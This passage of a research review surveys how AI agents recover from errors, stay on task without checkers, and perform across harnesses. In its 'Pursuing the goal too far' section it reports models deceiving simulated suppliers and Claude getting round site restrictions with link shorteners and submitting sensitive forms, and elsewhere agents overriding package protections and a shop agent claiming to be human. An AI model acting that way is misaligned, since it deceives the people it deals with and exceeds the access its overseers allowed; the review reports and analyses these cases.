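Tsui traces the gap to training data. In several common training sets, the typical example contains no words like "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers. In two sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words. Adding "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap.

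These errors were planted, however. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had really made as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. They probably couldn't have recognised many of the mistakes they missed, whoever had made them. *FoE* (2026) also finds that self-reflection removes very few reasoning errors in models trained by reinforcement learning.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

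In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) proposes the Error Depth Hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. A deep error might be a misreading of the problem, which is harder to fix than an arithmetic slip.

Li gave three models 500 maths problems each, then asked them to check the solutions they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, had made 30 errors and corrected 5 (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%) and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's.

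This evidence is weak. Even if DeepSeek's true correction rate were the same as the other two models' combined rate, it would correct five or fewer out of 30 errors about 12% of the time. The models also classified their own errors. DeepSeek's errors came from harder problems, since the weaker models failed on easier ones too. Comparing the models only on problems that all three got wrong would be fairer. None of the three is a reasoning model, so the hypothesis remains largely untested on the kind of model that now does long tasks.

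Li also asked Haiku whether each of its 148 wrong solutions was correct, and it recognised only 15 as wrong. So at least 28 of the 43 solutions it corrected were ones it had judged right. It seems to have solved those problems again from scratch rather than found a mistake.

### Four stages of recovery

In a long run, the agent has usually acted on its mistake, so it has to do more than fix an answer. It has to notice that something is wrong, find the cause, undo the damage and resume the plan.

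Suppose the agent moving a shop's records to a new database writes a script that multiplies every price by 100 to convert euros to cents. The old system already stored gift cards in cents, so a €50 card becomes a €5,000 card.

An agent may not notice a mistake when its script finishes without an error message. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) found that models correct such silent errors less often than those that trigger an explicit error signal. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs on websites and desktop programs. When agents repaired an error, they had usually noticed it within about one step. In one run, an agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure airport field, realised this at the next step and had reopened the airline's site three steps later. Some repairs took much longer, up to 78 steps.

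If the agent notices the €5,000 card, it may still **locate** the fault in the wrong place. For example, it might divide by 100 in the code that displays prices, which would show every ordinary product at a hundredth of its price. Li had models identify the wrong step in their solutions before correcting them. GPT-3.5 and Haiku corrected only about half as many errors as they did without this step, perhaps because they guessed wrong, while DeepSeek corrected eight instead of five. Better information can help. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), access to documentation raised recovery from errors in the details of a tool call by 21 points.

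Next, the agent has to **undo** the damage. It may correct the script but leave the wrong records in place, or run the script again and duplicate every gift card. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) led agents off course in desktop tasks, then checked whether they restored the earlier state well enough that replaying the original actions would complete the task. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rarely did so on their own. Explicitly telling agents to return to the earlier state raised success by an average of 17.86 points.

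The test is strict, because an agent can often fix a mistake without returning to an earlier state. If it has made the wrong word bold, for example, it can just correct the formatting. Still, the effect of the instruction suggests that agents have some ability to undo their actions but seldom use it unprompted. The instruction had little effect on how many tasks agents completed. Sonnet 4.6 went from 70.3% to 71.8%, which is within the noise, and EvoCUA-32B, which was poor at restoring states, fell from 54.9% to 51.6%.

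Even with the data repaired, the agent may **resume** badly, such as by starting over from the first table or forgetting that twelve tables remain. Bang and colleagues describe an agent that acted as if a font menu were still open after a terminal window had covered it. They also found that when few retries were available, continuing from a good earlier state worked better than restarting the whole task.

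Seeing a record of a failure can make it harder for an agent to recover from it. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) started agents from the state in which a weaker agent had failed. They completed 11.2% of tasks, compared with 26.3% from a clean start, though part of the gap may be because the weaker agent had failed on harder tasks. The agents did best when given only the damaged files, worse with a summary of the earlier actions, and worst with the full history. This fits with self-conditioning, although the mistakes were another model's.

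### How often do agents recover?

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) measured Qwen3-8B's recovery from its own errors on two sets of tasks. In BFCL-v3, the model carries out a series of requests by calling the functions of simulated services. In τ²-Bench, it serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and must follow company rules. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each run, marked every step with an explicit error, and judged whether Qwen3-8B later repaired it.

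| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one error | 79.38% | 96.04% | 83.68% |
| Steps with an error | 16.27% | 28.74% | 19.49% |
| Erroneous steps later repaired | 19.18% | 17.48% | 18.74% |
| Runs with errors in which the agent repaired all of them | 17.95% | 3.37% | 14.19% |

The model repaired a similar share of errors in both sets, but it rarely repaired every error in a τ²-Bench run. More errors per run would explain this. If the model has a 17.5% chance of repairing each error, it has only about a 3% chance of repairing both errors in a run with two.

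These rates are weak evidence about frontier models. Qwen3-8B is much smaller and completes only about 40% of these tasks, so many of its errors probably involve things it can't do at all. Larger models have much higher rates, including the models in Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026), which analyzes about 4,000 errors in coding runs.

| Source | Model | Type of task | Errors repaired |
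|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B | Calling tools | 18.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Websites | 32.8% |
| Duan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop programs | 45.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | Desktop programs | 60.9% |
| Duan and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop programs | 65.9% |
| Snorkel AI | Nemotron 3 Nano | Coding | 70.2% |
| Snorkel AI | Qwen 3 Coder | Coding | 83.5% |
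| Snorkel AI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Coding | 87.0% |

The rates in this table don't support a ranking of all the models. Nemotron 3 Nano, a fairly small model, has a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Snorkel AI counted a different kind of error. Its most common category was faulty commands, which immediately produce an error message. Snorkel AI also sells training data, and it used a language model to label the errors, while Duan and colleagues had three researchers check every label.

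Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and they don't support the Error Depth Hypothesis. On tasks where all the desktop agents made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%. In Snorkel AI's data, Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors and repaired the largest share. Stronger models may still make deeper errors, but in these runs their ability to repair errors improved by more than enough to make up for it.

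All of these models are now at least about a year old. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), which had frontier agents control robots, provides some newer figures. On RoboDojo, one of its 12 benchmarks, the agents recovered from 57% of failed actions by the end of an attempt. They succeeded in 63% of attempts that had no failed actions, 34% of those with one or two, and 9% of those with three or more.

Repairing only some errors may not be enough, because one remaining error can ruin a result. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired only some. Runs in the last group had at least two errors, so their tasks were probably harder.

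### How does training teach recovery?

Training a model to imitate examples of correction can work, up to a point. Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning texts, most of them unrelated to maths, and the gap between how well it corrected its own errors and the user's shrank by 76%, though the errors were again planted. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes two known problems with this kind of training. A model may learn to correct the mistakes in its training examples but not its own, or it may learn to give a good first answer and hardly revise it.

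Reinforcement learning avoids the first problem because the model practises on its own attempts. If only the final result is rewarded, an attempt that recovers from a mistake earns as much as one without mistakes, so training also makes successful recoveries more likely. But outcome rewards don't show which actions mattered, so if an agent takes 60 steps and fails, all 60 look equally bad.

Li and Cai's method, ReflectPO, therefore also estimates the value of individual steps. The model attempts each task several times, and the system finds points where attempts with the same history took different actions. Suppose eight attempts reach such a point and four of them succeed. Four of the eight ran the tests first, and three of those succeeded. The success rate is 75% after running the tests and 50% overall, so that action gets credit for a gain of 0.25.

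ReflectPO also has the model practise from states left by a mistake. The system looks for attempts that went worse than others from the same point, and for places where the agent got stuck in a loop. It restores the environment to its state after the mistake, and a stronger model writes a hint about what to reconsider. The agent continues from there and earns credit for how much it improves on the original attempt. The system removes the hint before updating the model, so the model learns to recover without one.

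This training raised Qwen3-8B's overall score from 39.6% to 45.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the Reinforce++ method added 1.7 points, giving credit for individual steps added 1.9, and practice from damaged states added 2.1.

The effect on recovery was small. Training with Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors the model made but barely changed the share it repaired. Compared with Reinforce++, ReflectPO raised the share of erroneous steps repaired by 2.49 percentage points and the share of runs with errors that were fully repaired by 2.70 points. The model trained with ReflectPO still left roughly four out of five errors unrepaired. Larger models might benefit more, but Li and Cai tested only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

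Some training may make models worse at recovering from mistakes. Bang and colleagues found that explicit instructions to recover helped general models much more than open models specialised in operating computers. They suspect that training on attempts that only move forward weakens a model's ability to go back.

### How much does a checker help?

The usual view is that models recover well from mistakes with a checker and badly without one. The cleanest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who gave the same models the same questions with and without the answer key, but those models are now very old. Results from agents mostly fit this view. Models correct silent errors less often than visible ones, and AISI cites weak feedback as one reason larger token budgets hardly help on HealthBench. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight frontier models on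 writing scientific test questions that followed set rules. The first attempts contained about one valid question on average, and having the models criticise and revise their own work brought only modest gains.

However, a checker doesn't guarantee recovery. In *CCTU* (2026), a program gave models detailed feedback on which rule they had broken when using a tool. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, no other model reached 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.57%. In Snorkel AI's data, agents recovered from only 16% of errors in which the computer couldn't find a server by name. The error message was clear, but the agents couldn't fix the network. In Multi-step SWE, many agents stopped with more than an hour left although they had information about which tests were failing.

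The second half of the claim is also too strong, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired about two thirds of its errors in desktop programs without a test suite. It did get some feedback from the screen, which shows, for example, when text has been typed into the wrong field. In Duan and colleagues' data, 172 of the 725 errors that agents repaired disappeared as the agent carried on, with no sign that it had recognised them.

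A checker mostly helps an agent notice an error. It helps locate the cause only if its message is specific, and it usually does nothing to undo the damage. Agents therefore recover well when the environment reveals an error quickly and precisely and they can reverse its effects. Coding errors often meet these conditions, but a wrong conclusion in an agent's notes may meet none of them.

### Repairing and retrying

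An agent that passes a test on its tenth attempt may have understood the problem, or it may have just tried different things until one passed. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being correct, at least one of ten attempts will be correct 97% of the time, even if the agent never diagnoses its errors. This works well if the checker accepts only correct work and attempts take little time and compute. But if the tests accept every correct version and also one in ten wrong ones, about 19% of the accepted versions will be wrong, however many times the agent tries. Retrying is also risky when attempts have lasting effects, such as sending an email to every customer.

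Success rates don't distinguish between the two. *LiveClawBench* (2026) comes closer. It measures how often an agent responds to an error by changing its call or switching tools, rather than repeating the same call or giving up, but it also counts random changes. Agent-Diff found a clearer difference in behaviour. Stronger models more often checked what an action required or broke it into smaller steps, while weaker ones tended to repeat the failed call.

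Some apparent repairs only remove the error message. When an operating system blocked the installation of a package because it could interfere with the system's own software, agents typically added an option that overrides the protection. Snorkel AI counts this as a recovery, and the task may well succeed, but the override could break something else on a computer that people rely on.

A better sign of a true repair is that the agent stops making the same mistake. Duan and colleagues found 200 pairs of errors in which the first repair didn't prevent this, and the agent later made another error of the same type. The agent repaired the later error in 76% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the later error was of a different type. Agents may be reusing a fix that worked, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

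## Do models stay on course when nothing checks their work?

Recent models usually keep working towards their goal even when nothing checks their work. But they make poor decisions that a checker might have caught, and they sometimes ignore limits on how they may reach the goal. There is less evidence here than for software or mathematics, partly because tasks without a checker are also hard to score. Much of it comes from agents running businesses, where feedback exists but is slow and noisy.

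### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, released Vending-Bench in February 2025. In some of the runs that collapsed, the agent had misread when a delivery would arrive and never resumed running the business properly. These collapses didn't coincide with a full context window, so lost history was probably not the main cause. Self-conditioning may have contributed, since an agent that acts on a false belief soon fills its context with its own confused messages.

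The successor, Vending-Bench 2, gives the agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and the score is its bank balance at the end. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists additions including suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, and the harness trims the history to fit a limit of 69,000 tokens. The agent has to rely on its notes and reminders for anything that has been trimmed.

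If the agent raises the price of cola in October and sells less, the price might be too high, but sales also depend on the season, the weather and the day of the week. It may take weeks of sales figures to find out. A test suite would report a fault within minutes and show which test had failed.

The table combines results from two Andon Labs sources, the *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is averaged over five or six runs.

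| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| A good strategy (estimate) | About $63,000 |

It's unlikely that any of GPT-6 Astra's runs collapsed early in the year. If one of the five runs had ended with nothing, the standard error of the average would have been at least $3,900, but Andon Labs gives a margin of only $1,074. This assumes that the published margins are standard errors or something wider. The same calculation rules out an early collapse for Opus 5, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Across the five models' 25 simulated years, no agent collapsed the way agents often did in early 2025.

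Even so, GPT-6 Astra made only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn. That figure is a calculation, roughly $206 a day for 302 days, so the gap between models and a skilled person is uncertain. But if it is roughly right, the models' main weakness on this test is now business skill rather than coherence.

Greater ability on checkable work doesn't reliably lead to higher profit either. Opus 5.5 did far better than Grok 4.7 on Multi-step SWE, yet Grok 4.7 ended the year with slightly more money. The two also finished within $200 of each other when their machines competed at the same location.

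### Claude's shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where it dealt with real customers, who are more inventive than simulated ones. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, which Anthropic named Claudius, could take notes, search the web, message customers and set prices.

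Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first phase, Claudius, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money, claimed for a while to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a shop, but saw ways to fix most of the failures.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before making an offer when a customer asked for a new product. Previously, it had just named a low price. The inventory system also began showing what Claudius had paid for each item.

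Both changes added a small check before a decision. Claudius could now find out whether a price was below cost, though it still had no quick way to tell whether it was running the shop well. This should work in other jobs too, since even very open-ended work includes some facts an agent can look up.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved about eight of every nine requests for lenient treatment of customers, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which makes it a poor substitute for an independent checker.

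It is hard to say how much each change contributed to the improvement, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period. Some of the improvement may also have come from the customers, who were employees and had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

The shop also still needed people to step in. Claudius and Seymour were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. In both cases the agent was trying to help the shop but made a bad decision that its tools would not have flagged.

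Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes similar trouble with the company's own real-world agents, which handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and judgement. None had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly intervened. One agent offered customers credit towards its happy-hour prices, in effect lending money on terrible terms.

### Drifting away from the goal

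Goal drift is an agent's departure from its original instructions during a run, often because of pressure or distraction. Project Vend produced examples of drift from both causes.

Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but when customers pressed it for discounts, it kept giving money away to those who asked nicely or persistently. Anthropic suspects that the models did this because they were trained to be helpful, and so made decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. The agents also distracted each other. Claudius and Seymour shared a channel for discussing business strategy, and Anthropic's staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped most of this.

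Forgetting probably doesn't explain either case. In the inbox experiment on compaction, agents deleted emails after their summaries had lost the user's instruction to wait, but Claudius's goal was part of its standing instructions, which a harness normally includes in every request. Having the goal word for word in the context is therefore not enough to keep a model on course if something else there influences its next action more.

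These are anecdotes from a shop that Anthropic kept changing, so they can't show how often drift happens or how quickly it sets in. Measuring that would require running the same shop many times, with and without customers who push for discounts, and comparing how far the agents' decisions moved from their instructions. The models are also old. Vending-Bench 2 tests newer ones, and its suppliers pressure the agent by quoting unreasonable prices. All the models in the table ended the year with far more money than they started with, which suggests that they resist this kind of pressure fairly well. But a friendly colleague asking for a discount may be harder to refuse than a supplier who overcharges, because the supplier is obviously an opponent.

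### Pursuing the goal too far

A model can also pursue its goal too aggressively. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 deceived their simulated suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

All of this behaviour is coherent by the earlier definition, because it serves the goal of making money. The score also rewards it, since the bank balance includes money from both honest and dishonest deals. The suppliers weren't real and the instructions emphasised profit, so the models may behave better in a real business. Still, a company that judged such an agent by its monthly profit would have no reason to suspect dishonesty.

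Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour of this kind on real websites, during tests and everyday use inside the company. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. For example, it reached data that required a token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In other cases, it submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have.

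Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). We can't tell from a collection of bad cases how often Claude meets a restriction and stops as it should.

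This fault is closely related to a useful ability of good agents, which is recovering from errors by trying another route when the first one fails. A web page may refuse to load because the server is overloaded, in which case trying again is sensible, or because the owner doesn't want automated visitors, in which case the agent should stop. These cases can look much the same to the agent, so it has to infer what the owner would want. The task's own feedback is usually misleading, because getting the data looks like success.

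### Work that people have to judge

In METR's judgement tasks from November 2026, people rather than programs grade the work. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

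Those two results can both be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. A design might have clear instructions, a workable scoring method and no serious errors, but measure something that nobody at METR wants to know. If that is what happened, models have become better at executing a design but still have trouble choosing a good one.

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The arguments probably come from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) also used to test Opus 5.5 in September. A model presumably does well if its scores are close to those ratings. If careful philosophers often score the same argument differently, even an excellent judge can't match the ratings closely, so the human result matters as a reference point.

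METR (2026) saw a similar contrast within a single model. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A test suite defines success in advance, so an agent without one has to decide what a good result would be before it can judge its own work.

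Models also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This is the most current evidence cited here, but a pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of progress, because a report that needs an hour of corrections would fail along with a useless one.

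### Is open-ended work stuck or only behind?

This evidence may mean that agents do long work well only where a checker keeps correcting them. It may also be that open-ended work is improving too, but from a lower starting point.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are closer to the first view. They see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, though they expect capabilities in general to keep improving quickly. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. This suggests that the papers weren't close to acceptance, which rejection alone wouldn't show, since leading AI conferences turn down most papers written by people.

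However, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. The clearest example is evaluation design, where models moved from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar. These are only two points on a verbal scale, so nobody can calculate a growth rate from them.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating two uses of a checker as one. During a run, the agent uses it to detect mistakes. During training, the developer uses it to decide which attempts to reward, and reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because programs can score those attempts automatically. If the missing checker matters mainly during training, better ways of rewarding open-ended work could close much of the gap, and agents might need no checker while they work. If it matters mainly during the run, training will help less, because some mistakes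 leave no trace that even a well-trained agent could notice.

Some evidence suggests that training matters. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that tasks with less easily verified answers may not have sped up in the same way. WeirdML, where models had no external tools, didn't show a similar acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't focused recent reinforcement learning on that setup. WeirdML also scores answers automatically, so checkable answers may not be enough to speed up progress if developers don't train for the task. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

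Whether the gap is growing also depends on how one measures it. Naam estimates that METR-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. If both doubled every 3.6 months, that ratio would stay the same and real work would remain about 18 months behind the benchmark, but the difference in hours would grow tenfold every year. For example, an agent with a horizon of 33 hours on benchmarks and one hour on real work would reach 330 and 10 hours a year later. One could reasonably call this a widening gap, because the difference grew from 32 to 320 hours, or say that open-ended work was catching up with last year's benchmarks, because its horizon rose from one hour to ten.

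So the size of the gap matters less to this dispute than how fast real-world performance is growing. Naam claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. If that holds up over a longer period, real-world performance is falling further behind METR's trend in months as well as in hours. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original collection, but people disagree about how to interpret that.

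Vending-Bench 2, which scores models in dollars, shows mixed results across generations. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus showed no sign of improvement, with $10,937 for version 4.7, $11,182 for version 5 and $9,235 for version 5.5. The drop from version 5 to 5.5 may be noise, since it is smaller than the margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5 alone.

The evidence on coherence is more one-sided. In early 2025, every model went off course some of the time when running a business with noisy feedback, but the leading models can now run one for a simulated year. This suggests that coherence itself doesn't depend on a checker, though the quality of the decisions still may. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's Matt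 Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Repeating the evaluation-design task with each new model would help, especially if the researchers scored old and new designs together without knowing which model had written them.

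## How well do models plan without an elaborate harness?

On tasks that would take a skilled person a few hours, strong current models succeed about as often in a simple harness as in an elaborate one. They still need software to give them tools and to keep a record of what they have learned, and losing that record can lower their test scores by dozens of points. There seem to be no comparable tests on projects that last for days.

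### From a bare loop to a team of agents

Harnesses differ in how much of the planning they take over from the model.

| Type of harness | Example | What it does for planning |
|---|---|---|
| Bare loop with a shell (a command line) | mini-SWE-agent | Nothing: the model divides up the task, keeps track of its plan and decides when to stop |
| Loop with compaction and notes | Anthropic's memory tool | Keeps the plan available after the history outgrows the window |
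| Planning prompts and special tools | Claude Code | Tells the model to write to-do lists and lets it start sub-agents |
| Fixed workflow or prescribed roles | Triframe | Makes the agent plan, propose and review in a set order |
| Team of agents | A project manager with eight programmers | Gives each agent one part of a job that another agent has divided |

Triframe, one of METR's harnesses, is an extreme case of a fixed workflow. Before every action, one sub-agent suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then runs only the highest-rated action. In a bare loop, the model has to do this deliberation in its own reasoning, but it can skip it when the next step is obvious.

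### The same model in different harnesses

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose harnesses with the ones Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in Triframe. METR then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, but that difference isn't statistically significant.

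METR also raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million tokens to 32 million, but its time horizon barely changed. The tie may have arisen because companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply.

Time horizons are imprecise, so METR's test could have missed a moderate difference. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used a more sensitive design and newer models. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and the open-source harness OpenCode, and repeated many runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. The table shows results for five of the models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each number is how many tasks the model solved in a single run.

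| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 26, 24 | 21, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No harness was best for every model. At the median, switching to another harness changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same setup again. Switching to another model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models. In Liu and Han's tests of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, removing the file-editing tools, removing the shell or using a Claude Code release from a year earlier changed the score by at most one task.

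Earlier studies reported much larger effects, but some of those probably came from faulty connections between harness and benchmark. In a study that Liu and Han cite, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

The clearest loss in Liu and Han's own data also seems to have little to do with planning. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses on the larger set. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at that limit failed.

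A harness can make a big difference when context is very limited. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a context window of 20,480 tokens. One version of the harness kept the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169, and the same settings helped three other models.

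Harnesses often differ more in cost than in results. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

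All of these results come from fairly short tasks. Only three of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks would take a person more than four hours, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents. An elaborate harness could still help on projects that fill the context window many times over.

### Pokémon with less and less help

Pokémon games are a longer test, since a person needs about 25 hours to finish one. In early 2025, Anthropic's David Hershey began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red. He wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period, according to Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay*.

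| Model and game | Help from the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red, early 2025 | Data from the game's memory, a navigation tool, a critic | Needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third of eight gyms |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue, May 2025 | A map, data on where the player can walk, special agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles | Finished |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Red, May 2026 | Walkable squares marked, a zoom tool, stored screenshots, but no critic | Finished |
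| Claude Fable 5, FireRed, June 2026 | Screenshots only, without maps or navigation aids | Finished |

The critic was a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's actions and tried to stop it from getting stuck. People supplied much of the foresight for Gemini. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it finished Blue and two other Pokémon games while people repeatedly improved its harness. Gemini later finished with less and less help, including one run without the map or the ready-made puzzle agents, although it could still write its own route-finding programs.

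*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave, in about 30,000 steps. It then spent months there, unable to solve puzzles in which the player pushes boulders onto switches. It often mistook the switches for items or decoration, and it deleted a note describing one of them while tidying its files.

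Opus 4.7 recognised the switches even without the zoom tool that its developer had added, probably to help with them, so better vision explains part of its success. It was also quicker to drop a failing approach, though it sometimes left a cave it could have solved, did something else and had to walk back. But after losing a close final battle, it remembered to buy healing items before trying again.

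It is hard to say how much the harness mattered, because Hershey kept changing it. Opus 4.7 could press more buttons per step than its predecessors, so its step counts aren't comparable with theirs, and nobody seems to have run the old models in the new harness.

Fable 5's run should be cleaner evidence, since Anthropic describes the harness as "minimal", but the company published no code, cost or number of attempts. For this reason, qingze built a harness of about 800 lines of code and had Fable 5 play a Chinese translation of FireRed, as described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. The model saw its own notes and one screenshot per turn, and the harness summarised the history every 20 turns. Fable 5 won the first gym badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

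Fable 5's reasoning drew on prior knowledge of the game, although its instructions had told it to trust only the screen and its notes. Right after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and start a fight. It also noted an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it. A model that can recall the plot doesn't have to work out the order of the main goals, so the Pokémon runs are better evidence of persistence and local problem-solving than of planning from scratch.

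A finished game is also weak evidence that a model can plan unless we know which system did the planning. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that isn't a language model and finished the game in under a week. It only had to pick from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 guided it through dead ends.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

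Puzzles offer a more controlled test. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, Blocks World (rearranging stacks of blocks) and River Crossing. In River Crossing, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. The models had no tools and wrote the whole solution in one answer.

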